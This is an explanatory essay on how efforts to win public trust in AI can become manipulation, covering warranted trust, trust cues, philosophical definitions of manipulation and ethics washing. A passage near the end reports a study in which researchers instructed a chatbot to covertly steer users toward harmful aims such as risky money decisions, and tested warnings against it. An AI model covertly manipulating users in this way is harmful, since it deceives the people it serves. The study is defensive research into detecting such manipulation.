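# When efforts to build public trust in AI become manipulation

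## What is the difference between earning trust and manufacturing it?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to rely on an AI system, or on the organisation behind it, when they would lose something by being wrong. A patient who acts on a chatbot's medical advice is trusting it in this sense. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make this reliance safe, whether or not anyone notices them. Examples are accurate answers and a developer that repairs the faults it finds. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other.

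Companies and governments want trust because people are slow to adopt AI without it. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes trust as a driver of AI use and distrust as a barrier. One definition it quotes describes trust as the willingness to accept AI and believe its suggestions. By that definition, an effort to build trust succeeds even when users believe wrong answers.

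Much of the effort to win public trust in AI relies on four kinds of trust cues, which are things people use to judge trustworthiness. A certification mark is a seal meaning that some organization vouches that a product or company meets a standard. A label is a notice on a product or a piece of content, such as a line under a picture disclosing that AI made it. An explanation is the part of an interface that shows users why the system gave its answer. Lab reports are documents in which AI developers describe their own tests and rules. The two kinds are the system card, which accompanies a new model, and the safety framework, which sets out what the developer will test and do as its models become more dangerous.

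### Why the public has to rely on cues

Hardly anyone can inspect a model directly, and Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) describe several obstacles in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The process that produces an answer is opaque, and companies choose what to disclose. In one of their examples, OpenAI names broad kinds of training data but withholds the composition of the dataset. And because training does not preserve access to sources, nothing in a generated answer shows when it is wrong, so users have to check it themselves.

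People judge whether to trust AI from whatever information is in front of them. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that many readers take fluent prose as a sign of truth, especially when it appears inside a search engine or email program they already trust. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, a 2025 comparison of a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, draws on a model by Schlicker and colleagues in which an accurate judgement requires cues that are relevant and available, and a person who notices them and uses them properly. A thorough safety test can't inform the public's judgement if the company keeps it private, and it will inform few people if it is on page 140 of a public document, where most won't notice it.

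This applies beyond AI. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that people in complex societies constantly deal with strangers, opaque institutions and expertise they do not share. They fall back on indirect evidence such as a brand name, a guarantee or an audit. O'Neill says these methods "will not be infallible, but they are not stupid". But she adds that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed, so they have every reason to copy the cues that honest people give.

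### A test for warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) distinguish warranted trust from unwarranted trust. They use "contract" to mean what a person trusts a system to do. A loan officer, for example, may trust a credit-scoring model to predict defaults but not to treat applicants fairly. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if this capability causes it, so that changing the capability could, at least in theory, change the trust. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted.

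One example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the two go together, but the interface does not improve the predictions. If users trust the model because the screen looks professional, they would also trust a worse model behind the same screen.

The definition leads to an experiment in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
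2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with a version that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

The amount by which trust moves indicates how much of it was warranted.

In a hypothetical example, two apps answer medical questions. The good app is right 90 times in 100 and the bad one 60 times. Researchers ask users how many of an app's next 100 answers they would act on without a second opinion. They ask first when neither app has a badge, and again after both have joined a scheme that sells a "Trusted AI" badge to any company. They ask a third time under a stricter scheme, whose assessors test the apps and reject the bad one.

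| Invented example | Good app (90 right) | Bad app (60 right) | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 70 | 60 | 65 | 10 |
| Badge on both apps | 85 | 75 | 80 | 10 |
| Badge on the good app only | 85 | 60 | 72.5 | 25 |

The paid badge raised average reliance from 65 to 80, so a company that tracked only the average would call it a success. Swapping the good app for the bad one, as the second step requires, still lowers trust by 10 points, the same drop as before the badge. Those 10 points are warranted because they depend on the app's quality. The 15 points added by the badge remain whichever app people use, so they are unwarranted even on the good app, where they harm no one.

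Calibration, the match between how much people rely on something and how reliable it is, has not improved either. Before the badge, users followed 20 too few of the good app's answers and the right number of the bad app's. Afterwards, they follow 5 too few of the good app's and 15 too many of the bad app's. The average error is 10 answers both times, but now fewer people ignore good advice and more follow bad advice.

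The stricter scheme uses an identical badge but removes it when the bad app replaces the good one, and trust then falls by 25 points. Whether a seal earns trust or manufactures it therefore depends on what happens to the seal when the product gets worse, which nobody can tell from its design. Trust is earned, in this sense, if the means used to win it would have failed had the product been bad, and manufactured if they would have worked just as well.

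Jacovi and colleagues define trust in a model and exclude trust in its developer. They hold that trust in a developer is trust between people, which luck and intention complicate, and that whether it is warranted in their sense is "ill-defined". Applying the test to a lab's safety report therefore extends their account. It still makes sense to ask whether readers would trust a lab less if it were less careful, but researchers can't make a lab careless to find out. The evidence has to come from comparing labs or from occasions when a lab's conduct changed.

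### How far trust moves in practice

Two experiments on medical AI come close to this test, and neither suggests that lay people's trust closely follows quality. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded a language model's answers to real patients' questions. Lay readers then rated these answers and answers by doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers most trustworthy, but rated the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors' answers. The accurate and inaccurate answers dealt with different questions, so the comparison is less controlled than one that changes the quality of a single system. Still, readers said they would probably follow the inaccurate answers, even where the advice was potentially harmful.

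In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied how much 418 people in the UK trusted a tool that assesses skin lesions for melanoma. Each participant judged one of five sets of 15 cases, and the tool's predictions were better in some sets than in others. The set a person saw explained 0.2% of the variation in overall trust in the tool and 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust. They found no sign that trust calibration improved as people worked through the cases.

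Trust might have held steady here simply because participants never saw the correct diagnosis. They saw only the photograph, a risk score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that mattered. Someone using a medical app is in much the same position and learns late or never whether the advice was right. Every set included both correct predictions and errors, so a starker contrast might have moved trust further. When Ventura and colleagues asked separately about trust in a prediction and about its trustworthiness, the two answers were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.93. Users do not seem to draw this distinction unprompted, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that depend on it.

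### What makes a cue a good one

If users mostly can't see a system's quality, they have to rely heavily on cues to judge it. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) set three conditions for what they call a warranted trustworthiness cue. The company must use the cue truthfully. The cue must be relevant, meaning that it reflects the system's ability, the intentions behind the system or the soundness of its process. It must also lead the intended users to well-calibrated judgements.

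The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a cue can meet the first two and still mislead. Suppose an app displays a seal from a certifier that checked how the app stores personal data. The seal is truthful and relevant to privacy, but if patients read it as a promise about the app's diagnoses, it raises their trust in diagnoses that nobody examined.

Other cues, which Liao and Sundar call prominent but irrelevant, have nothing to do with the model. Their examples are the surface look of a design and a link to an outside website. They cite a survey by the persuasion researcher B. J. Fogg, who asked 2,500 people what they noticed when judging whether to trust a website. The look of the design came up most often. Designers cannot simply remove such cues, since every app has a visual design. Liao and Sundar suggest making them less conspicuous while users are still forming a view, or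 adding a reminder that the design came from a template.

Liao and Sundar also want the industry to favour expensive cues, such as certification by an established review board or a record of passed audits, because they expect deceivers to find them harder to fake. The idea comes from evolutionary theory, where a signal is reliable because an animal without the quality it signals could not bear the burden of producing it. But Liao and Sundar count any investment of time, money or infrastructure as expense, which is looser than the theory, so a rich company with a poor model can afford plenty of certificates. They concede a related problem, that expensive cues may squeeze out small firms. Such cues protect the public only if they are more expensive for companies that do not deserve trust, and even a cheap test can protect the public if bad products fail it.

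### Weighing arguments and following shortcuts

Psychologists have long held that people are persuaded either by weighing the arguments or by following a shortcut such as "an expert said so" or "it has a seal".

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested when people are swayed by the quality of an argument and when by the expertise of its source. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording that argued for a compulsory final exam. Some students heard strong arguments backed by data, and others heard weak ones that relied on anecdote. Some believed the recording was based on a report by a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others believed the report came from a high-school class. Half thought the exam might begin the next year, in time to affect them, and half thought it was ten years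 off. The quality of the arguments had a larger effect on students who might have to sit the exam. The expertise of the source made a significant difference only among those who would not.

Liao and Sundar, drawing on the same line of research, stress that weighing an argument takes ability as well as motivation. Every student in the experiment could follow the arguments, so it does not show that people will weigh the evidence on AI once enough is at stake for them. A patient choosing a diagnostic app may care intensely but be unable to assess a test result, and is then likely to rely on the seal.

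Following the seal can be rational. Petty and colleagues quote the view that it "may be irrational" to scrutinise every message received in a day. The philosopher Neil Levy, in a summary of his book *Bad Beliefs* (2022), goes further and argues that many shortcuts are evidence. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates has a reason to follow a well-informed friend, because the friend's opinion is evidence about the evidence. Levy thinks lay people also do better on technical questions when they defer to experts than when they try to work out the answer themselves.

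On this view, the danger comes from people who plant false evidence for others to defer to, and Levy describes an environment already polluted with it. He notes that people give less weight to a speaker who has a motive to deceive. They therefore discount a company's praise of its own product, but they may not discount a seal from an outside body, even when the company chose the body and paid for the seal. Levy's argument also bears on what counts as manipulation, which is roughly influence that does not work by giving people good reasons. If a seal can be a good reason, a buyer's reliance on one does not prove that anyone manipulated the buyer.

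### Well-placed trust

O'Neill returned to the subject in a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, and called the aim of having more trust "stupid". She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. She said the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. Mistrust can be just as misplaced. In the earlier lecture, O'Neill gave the example of parents who refused the measles vaccine because they wrongly feared it was riskier than the disease. Jacovi and colleagues reach the same position for AI, arguing that if a system cannot keep its contract, its developers should want users to distrust it.

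In her 2009 lecture, O'Neill thought the polls generally showed trust falling while systems of accountability multiplied, but by her 2013 talk she saw little evidence in them of a decline. Her argument doesn't depend on a decline, because it concerns what trust is good for, whatever its level.

Other people decide whether to trust an organisation, so all it can do is be competent, honest and reliable, and give them evidence of this that they can use. In O'Neill's view, the best evidence comes from making oneself vulnerable. For example, the shop where she buys her socks accepts returns without asking questions, which would be expensive if its socks were bad.

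Much official evidence falls short of this standard. Patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, and parents read school league tables that are easy to follow but too crude to believe. Evidence about an institution has two audiences, the specialists who hold the institution to account and the public who must decide whether to rely on it. O'Neill did not think an institution could serve them separately, with "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

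## When does winning someone's trust count as manipulation?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. A doctor who explains a drug's trial results is persuading the patient, while one who threatens to stop treatment is coercing them. Flattery, guilt trips and exaggeration fit neither category. Dressing well for a job interview doesn't either, but few people would condemn it, so manipulation can't simply be everything between persuasion and coercion. Philosophers disagree about which of these influences count as manipulation. Trust cues such as seals and safety reports are among the disputed cases, because they involve no threat and may contain no false statement.

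### Hidden influence

A popular answer is that manipulators hide what they are doing. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert, in their sense, if people are unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025), Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether this changed the emotions they expressed. The experiment fits the description, since users could hardly have noticed which posts were missing.

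The account separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion because those two happen in the open. A robber, for example, wants the victim to see the gun. But the philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that some manipulation is just as open. He borrows the case of Janice, whose father doesn't want her to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". Janice cancels her trip, even though she may see exactly what he is doing. In another of Klenk's examples, an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

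Defenders of the hidden-influence account can deny that these are cases of manipulation. They can say that Janice's father coerced her if she could not resist the guilt, and persuaded her with a bad reason if she could. Klenk's second objection doesn't depend on the examples. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as the customer sees through him. Whether he manipulated the customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, and the natural remedy would be to educate customers and leave salesmen alone. One reply is that he still attempted to manipulate the customer, just as a liar whom nobody believes has still lied. That seems right, but it shifts the focus from what the victim noticed to what the manipulator was trying to do.

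Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy. But in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs evidence of it.

### Bypassing reason

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, proposed that a statement or action is manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and weigh up a choice. This definition covers open manipulation, such as guilt trips, but it may also cover things that aren't manipulative. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works mainly by causing disgust and may tell a smoker nothing new, yet many people would hesitate to call it manipulative. Barnhill (2016) questioned the definition in a commentary on Sunstein's essay, and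 Klenk adds that people often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings they never deliberated about.

The reply depends largely on the word "sufficiently", which lets Sunstein say that the photograph engages reflection enough, or that it is manipulative only to a small degree. But people who disagree about the photograph will also disagree about how much reflection a company or government owes its audience, because that is a question of values. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein (2016) answered his critics by separating what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it is justified. Someone could then call the photograph slightly manipulative and still defend it. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, he concedes that a legal right against manipulation risks being vague and too broad. He therefore recommends starting with bans on the most egregious practices, such as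 hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's money.

### Faulty beliefs, attention and emotions

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain norms. Under these norms, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him a false belief about his wife and making him unjustifiably jealous. The norm for attention is useful for judging trust cues. A company that fills its home page with award logos and puts its product's error rate in a footnote may create no false belief, but it draws attention away from what matters.

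Noggle describes the main difficulty for his own account in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Some manipulation works by pressure. A parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging for a new phone may have acquired no false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover such cases, arguing that acting against one's own better judgement is also a mistake, so all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. He grants that the claim about pressure may not convince everyone, and buying the phone to get some peace can indeed be quite sensible. The difficulty matters less for seals and safety reports, which work mainly through what people believe and notice.

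A more important problem here is whose standards determine what counts as faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to produce a mental state that they themselves regard as faulty. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, so a false belief counts as faulty even if the person spreading it thinks it is true.

### Indifference to people's reasons

Klenk's own definition concerns how the manipulator chooses a method. It has two parts:

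1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have to do, think or feel it.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk applies this to the reminders sent by Headspace, a meditation app. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them to show users why a moment's meditation would do them good, but they are if the designers wanted to increase use of the app by whatever means. This holds whether or not users notice the influence.

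Klenk concedes that this makes much of ordinary life manipulative, including a lot of commerce and of raising small children. He replies that "manipulation" need not be a term of criticism. The definition identifies the influence, and a separate moral argument has to establish whether it was wrong. In the encyclopedia entry, Noggle objects to such neutral definitions because people who call something manipulation are usually condemning it. The definition may also be too narrow to cover Janice's father, whom Klenk counts as a manipulator. The father thinks guilt is the appropriate response to worrying one's parents. If he is trying to make Janice see a reason he believes she has, he doesn't obviously disregard her reasons.

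### A true claim about a weak test

Suppose a company advertises its medical chatbot as "independently tested". The claim is true because an outside laboratory tested the chatbot without interference from the company. But the test had only 20 easy questions, and every chatbot on the market would pass it. Customers assume the chatbot passed a test it might have failed, so they trust it more. They would trust a much worse chatbot with the same label just as much, so the added trust is unwarranted. Whether the company manipulated them depends on which account of manipulation is used.

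If manipulation is hidden influence, the answer depends on how easily customers could discover the weakness. The company doesn't hide the phrase or its wish to sell. But if the laboratory keeps its questions private, customers can't easily learn that their confidence rests on a test that nothing could fail. If the company prints a link to the 20 questions beside the claim, the charge of manipulation weakens, even though hardly anyone would click it and most customers would be just as misled.

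Sunstein's definition gives the least clear result. The phrase does appeal to reflection, since a customer may reason that an outside laboratory has less motive to flatter the product than its maker does. That reasoning is sound, but the customer lacks the one fact that would change the conclusion. Whether an appeal that leaves out that fact engages reflection "sufficiently" depends on what the company owed its customers, which the definition doesn't specify.

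Noggle's account is more precise about the fault. Customers now falsely believe that the chatbot could have failed the test, and their extra trust depends on that belief. But in the 1996 version, whether the marketing team manipulates customers depends on what the team believes. It does if it knows the test is a formality, but not if it believes the test is demanding.

For Klenk, whether the company acted manipulatively depends on why it used the phrase. If it chose the words because they increased sales, and would have used them regardless of what the test could detect, it acted manipulatively even if the chatbot is excellent.

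### Whether the sender has to mean it

The accounts differ most on a company that never looked at the test. The company has no plan to mislead anyone, so it doesn't fit Noggle's 1996 description of manipulation, but it does fit Klenk's.

Two other philosophers discussed in Noggle's encyclopedia entry also think that requiring intent to mislead is too strict. Marcia Baron thinks it is manipulation if someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who have neglected her, which makes them feel guilty. Manne thinks the woman manipulates them even though she doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty.

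Organisations fit these descriptions at least as well as Joan does. The engineer who knows how weak a test is may never meet the person who writes the advertisement, so customers can end up with a false impression that nobody planned. Software can remove the intention altogether. The encyclopedia entry considers a program that tries versions of a web page and keeps whichever produces more of some target behaviour. Such a program might keep "independently tested" over "passed a 20-question screening test" because more visitors sign up. One could say that this isn't manipulation because a program intends nothing, or that it is manipulation in a looser sense. Noggle also mentions a third possibility, tracing the manipulation back to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it. This third view seems the most useful for claims about safety, because somebody chose sign-ups as the target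 and decided not to check what the winning words conveyed.

A sincere claim can therefore be manipulative on Klenk's account. Consider a founder who believes that the laboratory's test was rigorous but has never read it. If she would have advertised the test whether or not it was rigorous, she has disregarded her customers' reasons. A founder who read the test, asked a specialist and got bad advice has not disregarded them, because she was trying to give customers a real reason.

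A founder who means well but is sloppy is the difficult case. The encyclopedia entry describes Klenk's manipulator as negligent, which might include her. But Klenk's definition requires disregard, and in a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because the older word made manipulators sound lazy when many plan with great care. Sloppiness alone is probably not manipulation, but it can be evidence of it, because someone who wanted the claim to inform customers would normally have read a 20-question test before advertising it.

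### True beliefs for bad reasons

If the chatbot in the example is excellent, customers who trust it hold a true belief about it, but they may hold it for a bad reason. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose work the encyclopedia entry also covers, holds that manipulation can lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Noggle's norms lead to a similar conclusion, since the customers have a false belief about the test even though they are right about the chatbot.

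It is harder to say what is wrong when every belief involved is true. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. Philosophers have not settled whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating the patient. One defence is that the surgeon has to give one of the figures first. Noggle replies by analogy that although passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, a man on his way to a job interview isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

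An AI lab faces the same choice when it decides whether to write that its model refused 90% of dangerous requests or complied with 10%. It has to choose some wording, and it can use the one readers are least likely to misunderstand, give both figures, or pick whichever wins more trust. On Klenk's account, picking the wording that wins more trust is manipulative, even though the sentence is true and readers draw a true conclusion from it.

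### Warranted trust and a careful sender

Whether trust is warranted and whether the sender took care that it would be are separate questions. The test from Jacovi and colleagues, which checks whether trust would fall if the product got worse, answers only the first. All four combinations can occur:

| | The trust is warranted | The trust is unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender took care** | A company picks a test that has failed other chatbots and would have dropped its claim had its own chatbot failed. | A company states that its seal covers data storage only and checks that a sample of readers understands this. Many later customers still take it as a promise about medical answers. |
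| **The sender did not take care** | A company buys the best-known seal without reading the rules. The certifier happens to be strict and would have refused a worse chatbot. | A company advertises "independently tested" after a test that no chatbot could fail, and never asks what the test could detect. |

A company whose customers misread its privacy seal has made an honest mistake, at least at first. Once it learns of the misreading and leaves the seal unchanged, it is no longer taking care to avoid misleading them.

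The most awkward case is the company that bought a strict seal by luck. Klenk would call its conduct manipulative, because it would have bought the seal whatever the seal meant. Yet its customers received a good reason to trust the product, and it would be odd to call them victims. Klenk's view allows for this, because he defines only manipulative action and says that being manipulated needs its own account. A company can therefore act manipulatively towards people without harming them.

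Whether trust is warranted and whether the company took care are separate questions that need different evidence. An experiment can answer the first. To answer the second, researchers need to know why the company chose the claim. Its internal emails may show this, as may what it checked beforehand and what it did when it heard that people had misunderstood. Customers who rely on a misleading seal lose as much when the company is honest as when it is indifferent, so protecting the public means looking first at whether trust is warranted. How much to blame the company depends on the care it took, and whether the claim is legally deceptive is a separate question.

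### What happens when people see the manipulation

If manipulation works because it is hidden, exposing it should make it less effective. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people in the United States who asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer each person towards a harmful aim without revealing it. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might encourage high-risk decisions. Participants rated how true a related statement was on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot, and then rated the statement again.

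The researchers randomly assigned 250 people to an ordinary chat window and 238 to an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the manipulative wording, how the tactic might be affecting them, and which hidden aim it might serve.

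| | Ordinary chat | With DISARM | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| Trust that it had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 | 0.84 |
| Plan to act on its advice (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 | 0.52 |

Cohen's d expresses the difference between groups in standard deviations, and 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect. The warnings cut the average shift in belief by 78%. They reduced people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than they reduced how much people planned to follow its advice. Even with the warnings on screen, about 40% of users' messages offered no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

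This fits the hidden-influence account but doesn't prove it. DISARM revealed the influence and also explained how each tactic works and what harm the hidden aim could do, so the explanations may have contributed to the result. Klenk could add that the chatbot was just as manipulative after it was exposed, because it kept trying, though with less success.

The interface also had an advantage that a real one would lack, because it took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, which specified the tactic before each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier barely agreed with them. These results are roughly what one would expect if manipulation depends partly on the sender's aims, which may not show in the text.

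At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do and asked again about AI assistants in general. Both groups rated assistants as less useful and less honest than before the conversation. Comfort with acting on an assistant's advice without checking it fell from 3.29 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale in the ordinary group and from 3.47 to 3.07 in the DISARM group. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell clearly only in the DISARM group, from 4.61 to 4.18.

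Everyone in the study talked to the manipulative chatbot and learned the truth afterwards. Because no group talked to an honest one, the results can't show how much of the fall in trust came from the conversation and how much from the debriefing, or whether such warnings would make people distrust an assistant that deserved their trust. Participants trusted AI assistants as a whole less after learning that researchers had rigged one chatbot, which is weak evidence about any other. If people react the same way when a company's manipulation comes to light, its honest competitors will lose some trust too.

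## What does the charge of ethics washing claim, and can it be tested?

Companies also seek trust by publishing ethical principles, hiring ethicists or setting up ethics advisory boards. Critics call this ethics washing when a company displays a commitment to ethics instead of acting on it. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. Critics don't always mean the same thing by the charge, and no evidence could count against some versions of it.

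### The first accusations

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) is an early statement of the charge in print. Wagner credited the term to a talk by Chris Marsden earlier that year. He argued that ethics had become the new form of industry self-regulation, an easy option for governments that could not or would not regulate. One of his examples was Google DeepMind, an AI company that had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. He described a member of its ethics team who kept telling a conference panel how ethically the company acted, and who blamed the British government for the data sharing.

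Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning to base voluntary AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is law, but nobody can go to court over a guideline. He asked why the Commission did not simply apply the Charter to digital technology.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote those guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of its 52 members came from companies or their lobby groups and four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague drew up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as scoring citizens. Industry members pushed to delete the term, and the published text refers instead to "tensions" to be weighed. Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world, but he accused companies of keeping ethical debates going to postpone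 or prevent laws.

In *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, Obradovich, Powers and colleagues were more concerned with publicity. They wrote that some campaigns by technology companies create "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". They questioned initiatives such as Google's seven AI principles and an ethics panel at the software company SAP that included a theologian.

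### Two claims under one name

These critics make two different claims. One is that displays of ethics replace binding rules, and the other is that they replace change inside the company. A company that reformed itself in earnest and then cited the reforms to argue against a law would be helping to head off regulation without faking the change.

The EU guidelines offer some evidence on the claim about binding rules. The expert group also had to recommend laws, and Klöver and Fanta report that it broke off those talks in November 2018 because it feared it would finish the guidelines late. So the ethics work delayed the legal work, though the reason given was lack of time. The guidelines did not prevent binding rules, since the EU later passed its AI Act, which bans AI systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to fundamental rights. It is much harder to establish whether the Act would have come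 earlier or been stricter without them.

For the claim about change inside the company, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) give the most careful definition. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* defines ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways sufficiently aligned with the signal. Some earlier definitions depend on the company's intentions, but Biddle and colleagues leave intentions out so that outsiders can make the assessment. On their definition, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics washing. The accuser also doesn't have to prove any ethical theory, because the comparison is between the company's conduct and its own claims.

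They don't settle how large the gap has to be, but they suggest it depends on how far conduct departs from the claim and how much harm could follow, so overstating safety tests would be worse than overstating something trivial. The related term "AI washing" usually means something else. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, uses it for companies that exaggerate how much AI they have or what it can do.

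### How an ethics office can leave the work unchanged

Organisation theorists call the underlying mechanism decoupling. The classic account is a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, which Biddle and colleagues cite. Investors, regulators and the public come to expect a respectable organisation to have a certain structure, such as an ethics office. The organisation sets one up because it would look bad without one, and gains legitimacy by doing so. But taking the office's advice would slow the work down, so managers let the engineers carry on as before and avoid checking too closely whether practice matches policy.

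Nobody has to plan this. The ethicists may be sincere and their recommendations thoughtful, while the engineers never read them.

Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, describe a more deliberate practice, machinewashing, which they define as a strategy of misleading people about ethical AI through words, pictures, omissions or the AI system itself. In their model, companies first come under pressure from activists and the media while the law is uncertain. To protect their reputation and keep control of their data and algorithms, they make ethical claims, take symbolic steps and lobby. If this works, they gain an ethical image and may avoid stricter regulation.

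Seele and Schultz explain why machinewashing is harder to catch than greenwashing. Unlike an oil spill, a biased algorithm may show no outward sign, and a software update can change a product after someone has checked it. They built their model by analogy and did not test it on a sample of companies. The model treats machinewashing as a strategy, so it fits poorly where decoupling was unplanned.

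### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, including a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former diplomat. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

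The council lasted nine days. O'Brien and Lerman report in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that the privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, soon declined his seat. More than 2,400 Google employees then signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over remarks that staff called anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had ever met.

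Many critics thought the council's design was wrong regardless of who sat on it. Its members were unpaid outsiders who could only give advice, and Google's developers were free to ignore it. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a body needs the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research.

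Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on Google's advisory council, ATEAC, disagreed that it was all for show. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she writes that the council was to spend a whole day at its first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition, and that the people she spoke to at Google seemed deeply worried by the technology.

Biddle and colleagues quote the journalist Karen Hao, who called the council "the most acute example" of ethics washing in AI. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the announcement gave the public little reason to trust Google more, because a company that meant to ignore its advisers could have announced the same council. The council never gave any advice, so nobody can know whether Google would have followed it.

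Google's conduct in 2020 provides evidence both for and against the charge of ethics washing. Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), a Reuters report, describes a possible deal for Google's cloud business to supply a financial firm with an AI system that would judge who should get a loan. Google thought this market could be worth billions of dollars a year, but it turned the project down after an internal review committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against it. The account comes from the companies' own ethics chiefs, but it describes a specific decision with a likely cost.

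In the same year, Google introduced a "sensitive topics" review for its researchers' papers. In at least three cases it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). One company can therefore have an ethics committee that stops deals and a research review that softens criticism. Asking whether each of them is ethics washing makes more sense than asking whether Google as a whole is.

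### Telling a symbolic office from a serious one

Biddle and colleagues call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't change what the organisation does. Their test is whether the office has power. They use a 1971 theory of organisations, under which an office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty that matters, would be hard to replace, and is so central to other units' work that closing it would quickly disrupt them. Google's council would have failed this test, since research would have gone on much as before without it.

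They suggest questions that a journalist, auditor or regulator could put to a company. The answers would show signs like these:

| What to check | Signs of a serious office |
|---|---|
| Authority | Some projects need its approval. It can refuse them or demand changes, it has sometimes done so, and other units comply. |
| Access to decisions | It gives research teams specific requirements, and reviews projects before and during the work. |
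| Resources | Its budget and its qualified staff are large enough for the amount of AI work it oversees. |
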